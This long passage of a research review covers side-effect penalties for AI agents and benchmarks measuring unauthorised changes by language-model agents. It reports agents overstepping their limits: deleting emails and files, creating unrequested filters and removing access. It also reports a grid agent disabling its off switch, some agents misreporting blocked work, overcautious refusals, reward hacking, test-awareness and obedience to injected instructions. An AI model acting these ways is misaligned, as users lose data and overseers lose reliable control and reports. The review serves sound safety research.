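On a scale where 0 is the bad behaviour and 1 is the best possible, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. A penalty with the wrong baseline lowered both scores to 0. The penalty therefore caused the problem in those two tests, and the agent needed a penalty to behave well only in the box test. These results also assume ideal tuning, because the researchers chose the penalty weight β that worked best for each penalty in each test.

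In another test, the agent disabled its off switch under relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and also under a version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only losses.

### Preparing for the next task

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar measure from the simpler idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do another job in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can't later put flowers in it.

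When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward of

β Σᵢ F(i) γⁿ

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and n is the number of steps that task would take from the current state. (The agent also receives a small fraction of this at earlier steps.) A task that has become impossible adds nothing.

This version can make the agent interfere when the world is about to move by itself from one state to another and can't move back, as when someone is about to eat a dish. By holding the world in the earlier state, the agent keeps both states within reach. With γ at 0.99, the researchers' condition implies that the agent will do this unless the next task is at least 100 times as likely to need the later state as the earlier one.

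Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a baseline, an imaginary second agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the task. If the next task would take the real agent n steps and the imaginary one n′ steps, the term in the sum becomes γ raised to the larger number. The real agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if that task would have become impossible by default. They prove that, in a world without chance, the agent then has no reason to interfere.

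The table gives the number of interferences or side effects per attempt. In this vase test, the vase stands on the shortest path. In the last two columns, the agent collects coins with boxes in the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
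| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle them, but it prevented only about two thirds of the side effects.

In a world without chance, the method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Its main practical advance concerns delayed harm. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with predicted futures, the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty and the agent leaves it open. The future-tasks baseline is still the world in which the agent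 stayed at home and the vase is whole, so the agent closes the door.

However, this baseline also starts at the beginning of the task, so offsetting is a problem again. An agent that rescues a vase from the belt may put it back. Krakovna and colleagues point out that closing the door is also offsetting, and is welcome. Opening the door was only a means, whereas the rescue was the purpose of the task. They suggest making the reward depend on the vase being intact, rather than on the agent lifting it off the belt. The designer then has to describe the purpose of the task correctly, but still does not have to list possible side effects.

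Chance is harder to deal with. Suppose there is a 10% probability that someone will walk into the room and knock over the vase. The agent should not interfere if this happens, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. It therefore has to compare the world with what would have happened on this particular occasion if the agent were absent, not with an average over occasions. A simulator can replay the same occasion without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside simulations.

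### The list of features

Suppose a robot breaks a vase while cleaning and replaces it with an identical one before the owner gets home. Whether the robot has changed anything depends on which features we list.

| Feature | On the short list? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of the vase | Yes | Blue | Blue |
| Door | Yes | Closed | Closed |
| Who gave the owner the vase | No | Her grandmother | Nobody |
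| Age of the vase | No | 80 years | New |
| Such vases left in the shop | No | 5 | 4 |

Under the short list, the robot can reach the same states as before, so the relative reachability penalty is 0. If the description records only whether the door is open and which vase is on the table, there are four states. A robot that had done nothing could still reach all four, but this robot can reach only the two with the new vase, so the penalty is 0.5.

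A longer list does not always help. Suppose we add whether the dust on the table is undisturbed, which nobody can restore after wiping. There are now eight states. Replacing the vase makes four of them unreachable, and so does wiping the table. Both acts therefore get the same penalty of 0.5, though the owner would be upset about the vase and pleased about the clean table.

Krakovna and colleagues propose giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people's feedback. This would let the robot treat the vase as more important than the dust, but it would need evidence of what the owner values. It might get some of this evidence from how she has arranged the room, since she probably chose where to put the vase but not where the dust settled.

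Weights, like lists of permissions, can't protect an attribute that the agent's model leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. It may still drive fast through a puddle and soak someone on the pavement, because its model doesn't include people's dislike of being splashed. For the same reason, the car couldn't detect the harm by comparing the outcome with any of the three baselines.

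Software agents have the same difficulty. In a description that covers only the user's mailbox, sending an email just adds a message to a folder. *Small agents should know what their tools do* still classifies sending as irreversible, because the recipients have read the message. Each tool in its simulated office is labeled as only reading data, making a change the user can correct later, or doing something final. Small language models trained there learned to ask before taking final actions. But models that never saw the labels tied this habit to particular tool names and lost much of it with unfamiliar tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

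### What other people can still do

Like attainable utility preservation, relative reachability and the future-tasks method measure what the agent itself can still do. This can make damage look worse than it is. If a robot that cannot paint leaves a mark on a wall, the mark counts as irreversible, even though the owner could repaint the wall in an afternoon. It can also hide damage, as when the household robot changes the front-door lock and keeps the only key, which shuts out the owner but not the robot.

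Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, have the agent consider what others will be able to achieve after it has finished. The agent has a set of possible value functions V. Each gives the total reward that somebody could expect from a given state onwards, and P(V) is the probability assigned to it. In the version that penalises only losses, the agent's reward on finishing in state s includes the term

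γ α Σ P(V) min(V(s), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the starting state and α is how much weight the agent gives to others. If someone ends up worse off than at the start, the term falls. If someone ends up better off, it stays the same.

For example, suppose two people can each expect 10, and V is equally likely to be either person's. Moving a shared tool would change these values to 13 and 7. The plain average would stay at 10, so an agent using that average would be indifferent to moving the tool. The formula counts only the loss, so its average would fall from 10 to 8.5, and an agent using it would leave the tool where it is. In one of the paper's examples, several people want to play with a doll. An agent that uses the plain average moves the doll closer to most of them, while an agent that counts only losses leaves it alone because one person would have to walk further.

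The formula protects each person separately, but not each thing a person cares about. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. A robot could break the owner's vase, then tidy her kitchen until V was back at its old level.

Giving even a little weight to others' rewards can make a large difference. In another test, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with only one key, and the first agent's reward included a weighted share of the second's. When the weight was almost zero, the first left with the key and scored −24, while the second could not finish and scored −123. When the weight was between about 0.011 and 1, the first returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point, and the second scored −33.

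An agent that gives a large weight to someone's welfare may do much more than avoid harming them. In another example, an agent that cares a great deal about a gardener pays 50 to build a fence around the garden, which forces a third person to take a longer path.

The losses-only formula uses the starting state as its baseline. This is safe in the main experiments because nobody else acts until the agent has finished. In ordinary life, where others act too, this baseline would again give the agent a reason to interfere. For example, a diner who has eaten the sushi has less to look forward to than before, so the agent could raise its own reward by delaying the meal.

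A selective helper may also struggle to get the value functions, and *Be Considerate* does not say how to obtain realistic ones. Vague value functions would be enough for the front door, because nearly anyone who lives in a house needs to get into it, but a robot could not learn from them whether the vase came from a grandmother.

### Avoiding only large or irreversible changes

Perhaps an agent does not need an exact baseline. If it avoids large or irreversible changes, most of its mistakes will be small or temporary, and people can correct them. Results from the grid worlds give this view some support. When reversible changes carried no penalty, relative reachability with the simple inaction baseline succeeded in all three tests. The agent was not penalized for lifting the vase off the belt, so it had nothing to offset. *CASEL* (2026) likewise recommends that an agent check an irreversible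 transfer of money more carefully than a search, even if each has a 20% chance of being wrong.

This is good advice for most errands, but it doesn't prevent several kinds of harm. An agent still has to tell its own changes from everyone else's. If it tried to prevent all irreversible changes, it would take a customer's sushi to stop the customer from eating it. The task may also require an irreversible step. In the coin tests, picking up the first coin made it impossible to return to the start. An agent rewarded only for being able to return could then lose no more reward, and it pushed every box against a wall.

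Other changes are reversible, but nobody reverses them in time. A robot that keeps the only key could give it back, so relative reachability with γ = 1 does not penalize it, even while the owner is locked out. The friend who spends the fish money on wine could return the bottle tomorrow, but that would be too late to buy fish for tonight's dinner.

An agent also has to recognise which acts it can't undo, and even reading a record can be one of them. In the 60 small worlds of *Seen Is Set in Stone*, the agent should leave some records unread, must read others, and should read some even though it loses something by doing so, so neither "always look first" nor "never look" works in every world.

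### Tests on language models

Language models do not seem to avoid the box-in-the-corner mistake by default. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models from 2025 a text version of the box test. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not mention the goal or safety. A hidden score subtracts points for leaving the box stuck, with 10 points subtracted for pushing it into the corner. For every model, this score was 6.4 to 9.5 points below the visible score.

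*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gave the same kind of test to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The short path earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones, and the safe path earns 43 of each. Without warnings, the models' median hidden scores were between 35 and 38. When the models were also told which steps had been dangerous, but not why, and could write rules for themselves between rounds, both reached a median of 43. One of these rules was that entering the box's square from the north is dangerous. When 10% of safe steps were wrongly flagged as dangerous, Claude's score fell back to 35. The warnings came from the hidden score, so this method needs someone who can already recognise a harmful change.

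*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a side-effect measure. Before a language-model agent changes anything in a customer's records, a program looks for a way to undo the change. It gives the change a high score if it can be reversed exactly, a lower one if undoing it involves a loss such as a cancellation fee, and 0 if it can't be undone. A plan gets the score of its worst step, and the program blocks plans that score below 0.8.

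Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in three kinds of customer service. For airline bookings, the average task score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two strongest. In retail, it fell for five of the six. Overall, it rose in 8 of 18 cases. A likely reason for the losses is that customers often want something final, such as a cancelled order. Kang and colleagues say that their score measures whether an action is recoverable, not whether the user authorised it, and that task scores do not show how much harm the program prevented. The program also depends on a handwritten list of effects, so it has the same weakness as the short list for the vase.

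Overman and Bayati also tried a penalty derived from attainable utility preservation on language-model agents. None of these studies tests relative reachability or the future-tasks method itself on a language model. The exact versions of these methods by Krakovna and colleagues compare reachability across all states, which is impractical for an office network. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much control agents have over outcomes, but does not penalise them for changing that control.

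*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to *Be Considerate*, rewards gains in people's options. It trains coding assistants to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Another model estimates how likely each piece of text is, and the assistant learns to continue only while the probability of the whole continuation stays above a threshold. If three successive pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant writes the first two and leaves the third to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, although it made 38% fewer suggestions. This is a working example of selective help, in a setting where the programmer can see and reject every suggestion.

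Agents that act without such a check need another standard. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares an agent's actions with a written boundary of what the user's request authorised, so there is no need to work out what would have happened without the agent. An email the user never asked for is outside the boundary, even if the agent can recall it.

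## Whether present AI agents stay within their instructions

To test whether an agent stays within its instructions, someone must first decide which changes each request authorises. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does this for SABENCH, a collection of 201 office tasks from October 2026.

Each task begins with a simulated mailbox, calendar and list of support tickets. The agent, a language model, receives the user's request and the contents of all three. It can then send emails, move meetings, close tickets and so on. The agent may read anything, but a program compares the agent's changes with the authorised ones and counts any extra change as collateral damage. The only exception is marking an email as read after dealing with it.

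In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about a software fault that already has an open ticket. Four of the 11 models replied to the client and then added a comment to the ticket. The comment may have been useful, and only colleagues would see it, but nobody had asked for it. A test that checked only for the reply would not have detected the comment.

SABENCH measures whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did. Each task contains one of four traps, so its rates of unauthorised changes are probably higher than in a random sample of office work.

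| Trap | Example of a request | Unauthorised change | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Two emails match, and the agent forwards one without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | The agent also comments on a linked ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | The agent answers an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
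| Cascade | Move a review meeting to 11am | The agent also sends new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Each model tried each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also caused damage.

That last figure includes 45 ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no finished job to check, so the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. Without them, only 4.1% of successful runs caused damage, which is the best estimate in the study of how often an agent does what the user wanted and also disturbs something else.

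On the same 156 unambiguous tasks, 8.4% of runs caused damage. More than half of those runs also failed at the task, for example because the agent answered the wrong email. The damage in these failed runs came more from doing the wrong thing than from doing too much.

### When records are linked

A selective helper should find it easiest to leave other things alone when they have no connection to its target. SABENCH includes targets that stand alone, targets that outside recipients can reach, targets that belong to a series or thread, and targets with related records in other tools. The table divides the results by target type and by whether the request was ambiguous. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the number of tasks of each type.

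| The target | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands alone | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Is within reach of outside recipients | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Belongs to a series, thread or group of tickets | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Has related records in other tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

Damage was about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records elsewhere. The researchers call this an association rather than a cause, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

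Agents caused more damage among linked records than among separate ones only when the request was ambiguous. In those cases, they usually asked which record was meant when the possible targets were separate, but usually guessed when the targets were linked. For example, if one thread contained two emails with the same name, an agent might forward one of them without asking.

Links between records seem to be dangerous mainly because they make it harder for an agent to see that it doesn't know what the user meant. The danger is different in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where an agent takes resources from other attributes because this helps with its goal, whereas an agent gains nothing by forwarding the wrong email. Only 21 of the ambiguous tasks involved linked records, and many of those were variations on the same situation, so replacing a few tasks could change the result considerably.

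### Which models, and whose boundary

The rate of damage ranged from 5.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It was 7.5% for GPT-5.4, 11.9% for GLM-5, 12.4% for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4-mini, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had rates between 17% and 24%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all their models on this list, so these figures are for agents from early 2026.

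Differences in skill explain little of this spread. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek caused damage three times as often. Some of the spread reflects how readily a model holds back. Gemini 3.1 Pro caused the least damage, but it also stopped to ask an unnecessary question most often, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

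All these figures depend on where the researchers drew the boundary. They asked three people who had not worked on the study to judge 106 possible changes without seeing the official answers. A clear majority said yes or no in 78 cases, and agreed with the official answer in 72 of them. In the other six, the official answer was stricter. The remaining 28 changes had no clear majority, so about a quarter of the sample had no agreed boundary for an agent to respect.

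The judges also disagreed with some of the ambiguity labels. They thought a question was necessary in 10 of 13 tasks labeled ambiguous, and in 8 of 48 tasks without that label. An agent that asked in those eight tasks would have lost marks for a question the judges considered reasonable.

Agents still make unauthorised changes under a looser boundary, but less often. If the agent may make any further change to a record it already has permission to change, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 13.3%. If only changes visible to outsiders count, it falls to 7.6%, though Qwen 3.5 Plus still causes almost six times as much damage as Gemini 3.1 Pro on this measure. In the unambiguous tasks, 70% of the unauthorised changes affected something the agent had no permission to touch at all.

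### Making agents ask, and telling them their limits

The instructions in SABENCH already required every model to ask about ambiguous requests instead of guessing. The researchers then tested three models under a stricter policy, which required the agent to ask for confirmation before changing anything the user had not named or anything outsiders would see. They ran this test on all the ambiguous tasks and the clear tasks with linked records, 115 in total.

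| Model | Damage before | Damage after | Goal met before | Goal met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 95.7% | 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 93.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The policy cut damage by 52% to 71%, but the agents met the goal less often, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Ambiguous tasks automatically count as successes, so the whole drop comes from the 70 clear tasks, where it is 21 to 27 points.

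This probably overstates how many jobs would fail in ordinary use, because nobody in the test answers the agent's questions, and a job that needed only a quick yes counts as a failure. But a real user would have to answer those questions, and might approve things out of habit, as OpenAI worries. The test also leaves out mistakes the agent might make after hearing the answer.

A milder policy required the agent to list its intended changes before making them. This lowered task completion by only 2 to 7 points, but the reduction in damage was statistically clear only for Qwen 3.5 Plus, from 24.3% to 13.0%. Listing changes does not help when the agent is confident about a wrong item on the list.

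Another approach is to state the boundary in the request. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a test with 500 coding scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the instructions stated what it was authorized to do, but took them in 17.1% of runs when the experimenters removed that statement. Agents running in software that asks before continuing also took unrequested actions much less often than agents in more permissive software.

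According to the survey, the result suggests that the agent responds to a sentence about its scope and does not work out its limits from the task. That may be right, but the sentence also gives the agent information. A new employee would also overstep more often if nobody said which files were off limits. Either way, the result gives practical support to the permission view, because present agents can follow a stated boundary much better than they can guess one.

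### Coding tasks that provoke harm

A coding agent can run commands on a computer, so its mistakes may affect any file it can access. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for tasks in which such an agent does the job correctly but causes harm in the process.

The study began with 200 ordinary tasks that already had tests of whether the agent's program worked. A language model slightly reworded each task to leave something unspecified or give the agent more discretion. The model also wrote a test for one harm that the new wording might lead to, such as deleting an unrelated file. The new wording could not request or mention the harm.

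An agent then tried the reworded task. If the agent passed the original test and also caused the harm, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise the rewording model received the results and tried again, up to five times in all.

In one task, the user wants a script that appends the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. The original request said the script must work when run several times, and the new version adds that it should not append the same content twice. An agent met this requirement by having the script empty the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, but the user lost the contents of a file that nobody had asked the agent to change. The script could instead have checked whether the merged file already contained the lines.

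The search produced 1,046 tasks of this kind. Two language models scored them on points such as whether the harm was really unintended and whether the test detected it correctly, and the researchers kept the best 150. They then tried these on four more capable agents that had played no part in making them. These were the results, published in November 2026:

| Agent | Did the job | Did the job and caused the harm | Did the job safely |
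|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Newer models have since superseded all four.

Every task in the collection had already led another agent to cause harm, and most had needed several rounds of rewording, so the results do not show that coding agents cause harm in more than half of their work. The search succeeded on the first rewording only 16% of the time with one rewording model and 21% with the other. Even these are not rates for ordinary requests, because the rewording models were used to find wordings that cause trouble.

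Stronger agents did not avoid most of the harms that the first agents caused, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Different models seem to share a tendency to treat whatever the user left out as open to change. For about two thirds of the combinations of agent and task, the search needed at most five attempts to find a harmless-looking wording that led to harm.

Some of the 150 tasks may be unfair to the agents. Three people checked a sample of 25, and a majority judged 21 of them to be realistic requests with an unintended harm and a correct test. If the same share holds for the whole collection, about 24 tasks are faulty. Even if the agents had failed on all of those, they would still have caused harm in about half of the others.

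Chen and colleagues do not weigh how serious the harms are. About half of the tasks involve deleting or emptying files, and about a quarter involve giving people more access than they need. One of the milder harms is searching for files outside the folder the user named. The tests may also miss some harm, because each checks for one particular harm and only in the final state of the computer. An agent could make a private file public, then make it private again, and still pass.

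*ClashBench* (2026) examines the danger that an agent will succeed by interfering with other useful work on the same machine, which is closer to the example of the shared budget at the dinner.

### Doing far more than the job needs

An agent may understand what a user wants and still go much too far. In April 2026, *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues) reported several examples from simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive.

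Claude Opus 4.6, asked to do a one-time mailbox cleanup, created more than 23 permanent filters that would have kept sorting new mail afterward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to lock down sensitive files, also removed public access to a draft blog post that its owner had shared on purpose. GLM-5 removed someone from an engineering channel without checking whether the person was on leave.

In each case the agent pursued a goal the user had, such as a tidy mailbox or better security, but extended it to things the user would have treated differently. A rule against irreversible changes would not have helped much, since someone could delete the filters, share the draft again and invite the person back once the user noticed the changes.

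The collection has 44 tasks, of which 24 test whether an agent takes a harmful action. On each of these 24, an agent scores zero if it does nothing and below zero if it causes harm. Li and colleagues tested six models with several kinds of software for running them. When the agents had documentation for the tools and a set of general rules, they completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and took an unsafe action in 7% to 33% of the safety tests.

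These rates include overreach, leaks of confidential information, and cases where an agent obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a document. Li and colleagues designed the tests to provoke violations and note that rates in more natural tasks could differ.

Five of the six models also appear in SABENCH, so we can compare the two. Li and colleagues' figures in this table are for OpenClaw, the only agent software they used with every model.

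| Model | Collateral damage in SABENCH | Unsafe actions in ClawsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.5% | 7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.4% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.4% | 23% |

The same two models have the lowest rates in both tests, although the tasks and scoring differ. This suggests that the tests measure a fairly stable trait of a model. But the differences in ClawsBench are uncertain because it has so few tasks, and no difference between two models was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

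Inaction explains some of the low scores here too. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs after a warning that authentication was off. Agents without documentation or rules took almost no unsafe actions on OpenClaw, but only because they could hardly do anything. A user who compares agents only by their rate of damage might therefore choose an unhelpful one.

The general rules, such as changing only what the task requires and never leaking confidential information, did not reliably make agents safer. With Google's agent software, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 48% of safety tests when it had only the documentation, and in 33% when it also had the rules. On OpenClaw, its rate rose from 18% to 23% when the rules were added.

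The rate of unsafe actions was 10.4 percentage points higher on tasks that involved more than one service than on tasks that involved only one. This resembles SABENCH's result for records in different tools. However, Li and colleagues say that their tasks with several services may simply have been more complicated, and neither study compares equally difficult tasks that differ only in how closely the records are connected.

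### What developers report

Developers also test their own models for unrequested changes, usually before release, and can test newer models than outside researchers can. OpenAI's results have both improved and worsened during 2026. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

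Chen and colleagues found no such increase. In their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused slightly less harm than GPT-5.5 Pro, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Each of their tasks tests for one particular harm, while OpenAI considered any attempt to go beyond the user's intent, so both findings could be correct.

OpenAI found its next model, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions in realistic work settings, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* also reports an internal test of difficult business situations, such as one where an agent might share a dashboard too widely. Astra had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

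These percentages mean that for every 100 unintended outcomes from GPT-5.6 Sol, there would be about 43 from Claude Fable 5.1 and 11 from GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, if the test is fair. But the announcement doesn't give the actual rates, so a business can't work out how often Astra would make an unwanted change. OpenAI also found that asking for confirmation and having an automated reviewer check actions further improved the results for both of its models, including its best at the time. Outside checks also helped the models in SABENCH.

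In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and performed about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, make these omissions much less common.

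Omissions from an agent's account matter because the user relies on that account to know what the agent did. If a file is missing and the agent substitutes a guess without saying so, the user may accept the work unaware that part of it was never checked. An agent can therefore make fewer improper changes and still leave the user less able to find the ones it makes.

The tests may also be getting less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he regards similar scores as a sign of decline. This would follow if models behave better when they recognise a test. A model's awareness of a test makes a good score weaker evidence about ordinary use, though it does not by itself show that the model changed its behaviour.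 The same doubt applies to tests by outside researchers, since a simulated office may be easy to recognise.

### Evidence from outside the tests

Individual cases of agents departing from their instructions are easier to find than figures for how often it happens. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour the company had observed over the previous six months. Li and colleagues cite a case in which an agent deleted hundreds of emails after the software shortened its record of a long session to save space, leaving out the safety instructions.

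The deleted emails show that an agent may follow a boundary at the start of a job and stop following it later, even though the user never withdrew it. Short tests can miss this. Each SABENCH run stops after at most 16 steps, and the researchers do not claim to cover long jobs or an agent's memory from one session to the next.

Cases like these show what can go wrong but not how often it does, since nobody counts the jobs that went well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an approach closer to ordinary work, in which OpenAI tried to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating the traffic that its coding agent receives inside the company. But programmers at an AI company may give an agent different jobs and clearer instructions than most people do.

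Measuring directly how often agents exceed their instructions would require knowing the limits of each real request, and users seldom write these down. Somebody would have to review an agent's changes afterwards and decide which ones the user had authorised. The three judges in the SABENCH audit reached no clear majority on about a quarter of the changes, even though the tasks were short and invented and the judges had all the relevant information. The user could settle many such cases, but only for changes they know about.

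## Whether agents notice that they are unsure, and whether noticing stops them

When an agent forwards the wrong one of two similar emails, the record of its actions shows the mistake but not the cause. The agent may have overlooked the second email, noticed both and picked one anyway, or asked a question so vague that the answer didn't help. The damage looks the same in the first two cases. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found the highest risk of damage on ambiguous requests like this one.

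To help selectively, an agent has to recognise that it doesn't understand something, leave it unchanged, and often ask a question that would resolve the doubt. It matters which step failed because the remedies differ. For example, training an agent to recognise its doubts does little good if it then acts on a guess.

### Recognising a gap

A simple way to test recognition is to ask a model questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. The model may answer or admit that it doesn't know. The firm then counts the wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. For example, a model that fails on 40 questions, giving wrong answers to 10 and declining the other 30, has a guessing rate of 25%. (The firm calls this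 the hallucination rate.)

The first four figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the last two from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Google's models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort.

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
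| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Knowing more does not make a model better at recognising what it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5's scores imply that it answered more questions correctly, about 65%, but also more wrongly, about 17%. The rate of guessing can also change a lot between models from one company. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more than GPT-6 Astra.

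These figures are only indirect evidence of how an agent handles uncertainty about what a user wants. A factual question calls for a particular date or name, so it is clear what the model needs to know. A request to forward the "Q3 Plan" email sounds complete, so the agent has to discover that something is missing. Declining is also easier in the factual test, because the model loses nothing by refusing, while an agent that stops leaves a job undone. A model with a low guessing rate on the factual test might therefore still act on guesses about what a user wants.

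The wording of a request is not enough to reveal such a gap, so an agent may have to inspect its environment before it can tell that it is unsure. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine what the agent should do. For example, "Forward the Q3 Plan email" is a complete instruction unless the mailbox contains more than one such email.

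In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of gap in their instructions lead agents to ask questions. They took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and made six incomplete versions of each by making the goal (what to produce), the context (such as which source to use) or the limits (what the agent may access or change) either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four kinds of agent software, tried every version, including the complete one, three times, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions.

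| Instructions | Finished the job | Respected the limits | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
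| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, probably because they couldn't continue without it. When a limit was missing, they could continue, and they finished the job as often as with complete instructions, but none of those runs respected the limits. A selective helper is usually in this position. The friend can buy wine without thinking about the food, so nothing about the errand reminds him that he doesn't understand the food.

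The zero in the last row exaggerates the problem, because no one had told the agents the rule. Huang and colleagues also supplied tools that made violations easy, for example by giving access to protected information. A better measure of recognition is how often agents asked about their limits. They did so in only about one run in twenty, even though many of the tools gave access to things the job did not require.

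The rate of asking is still an imperfect measure, because an agent may notice a gap and say nothing. One model, GLM-5.3, left the job unfinished without breaking any limits in 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal. It asked a question in 55 of those 112 runs, and in the other 57 it may have held back deliberately or simply failed.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, uses agents' replies to sort them into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption is reasonable when the result is a report, because the user can reject the report and ask for another, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent an email.

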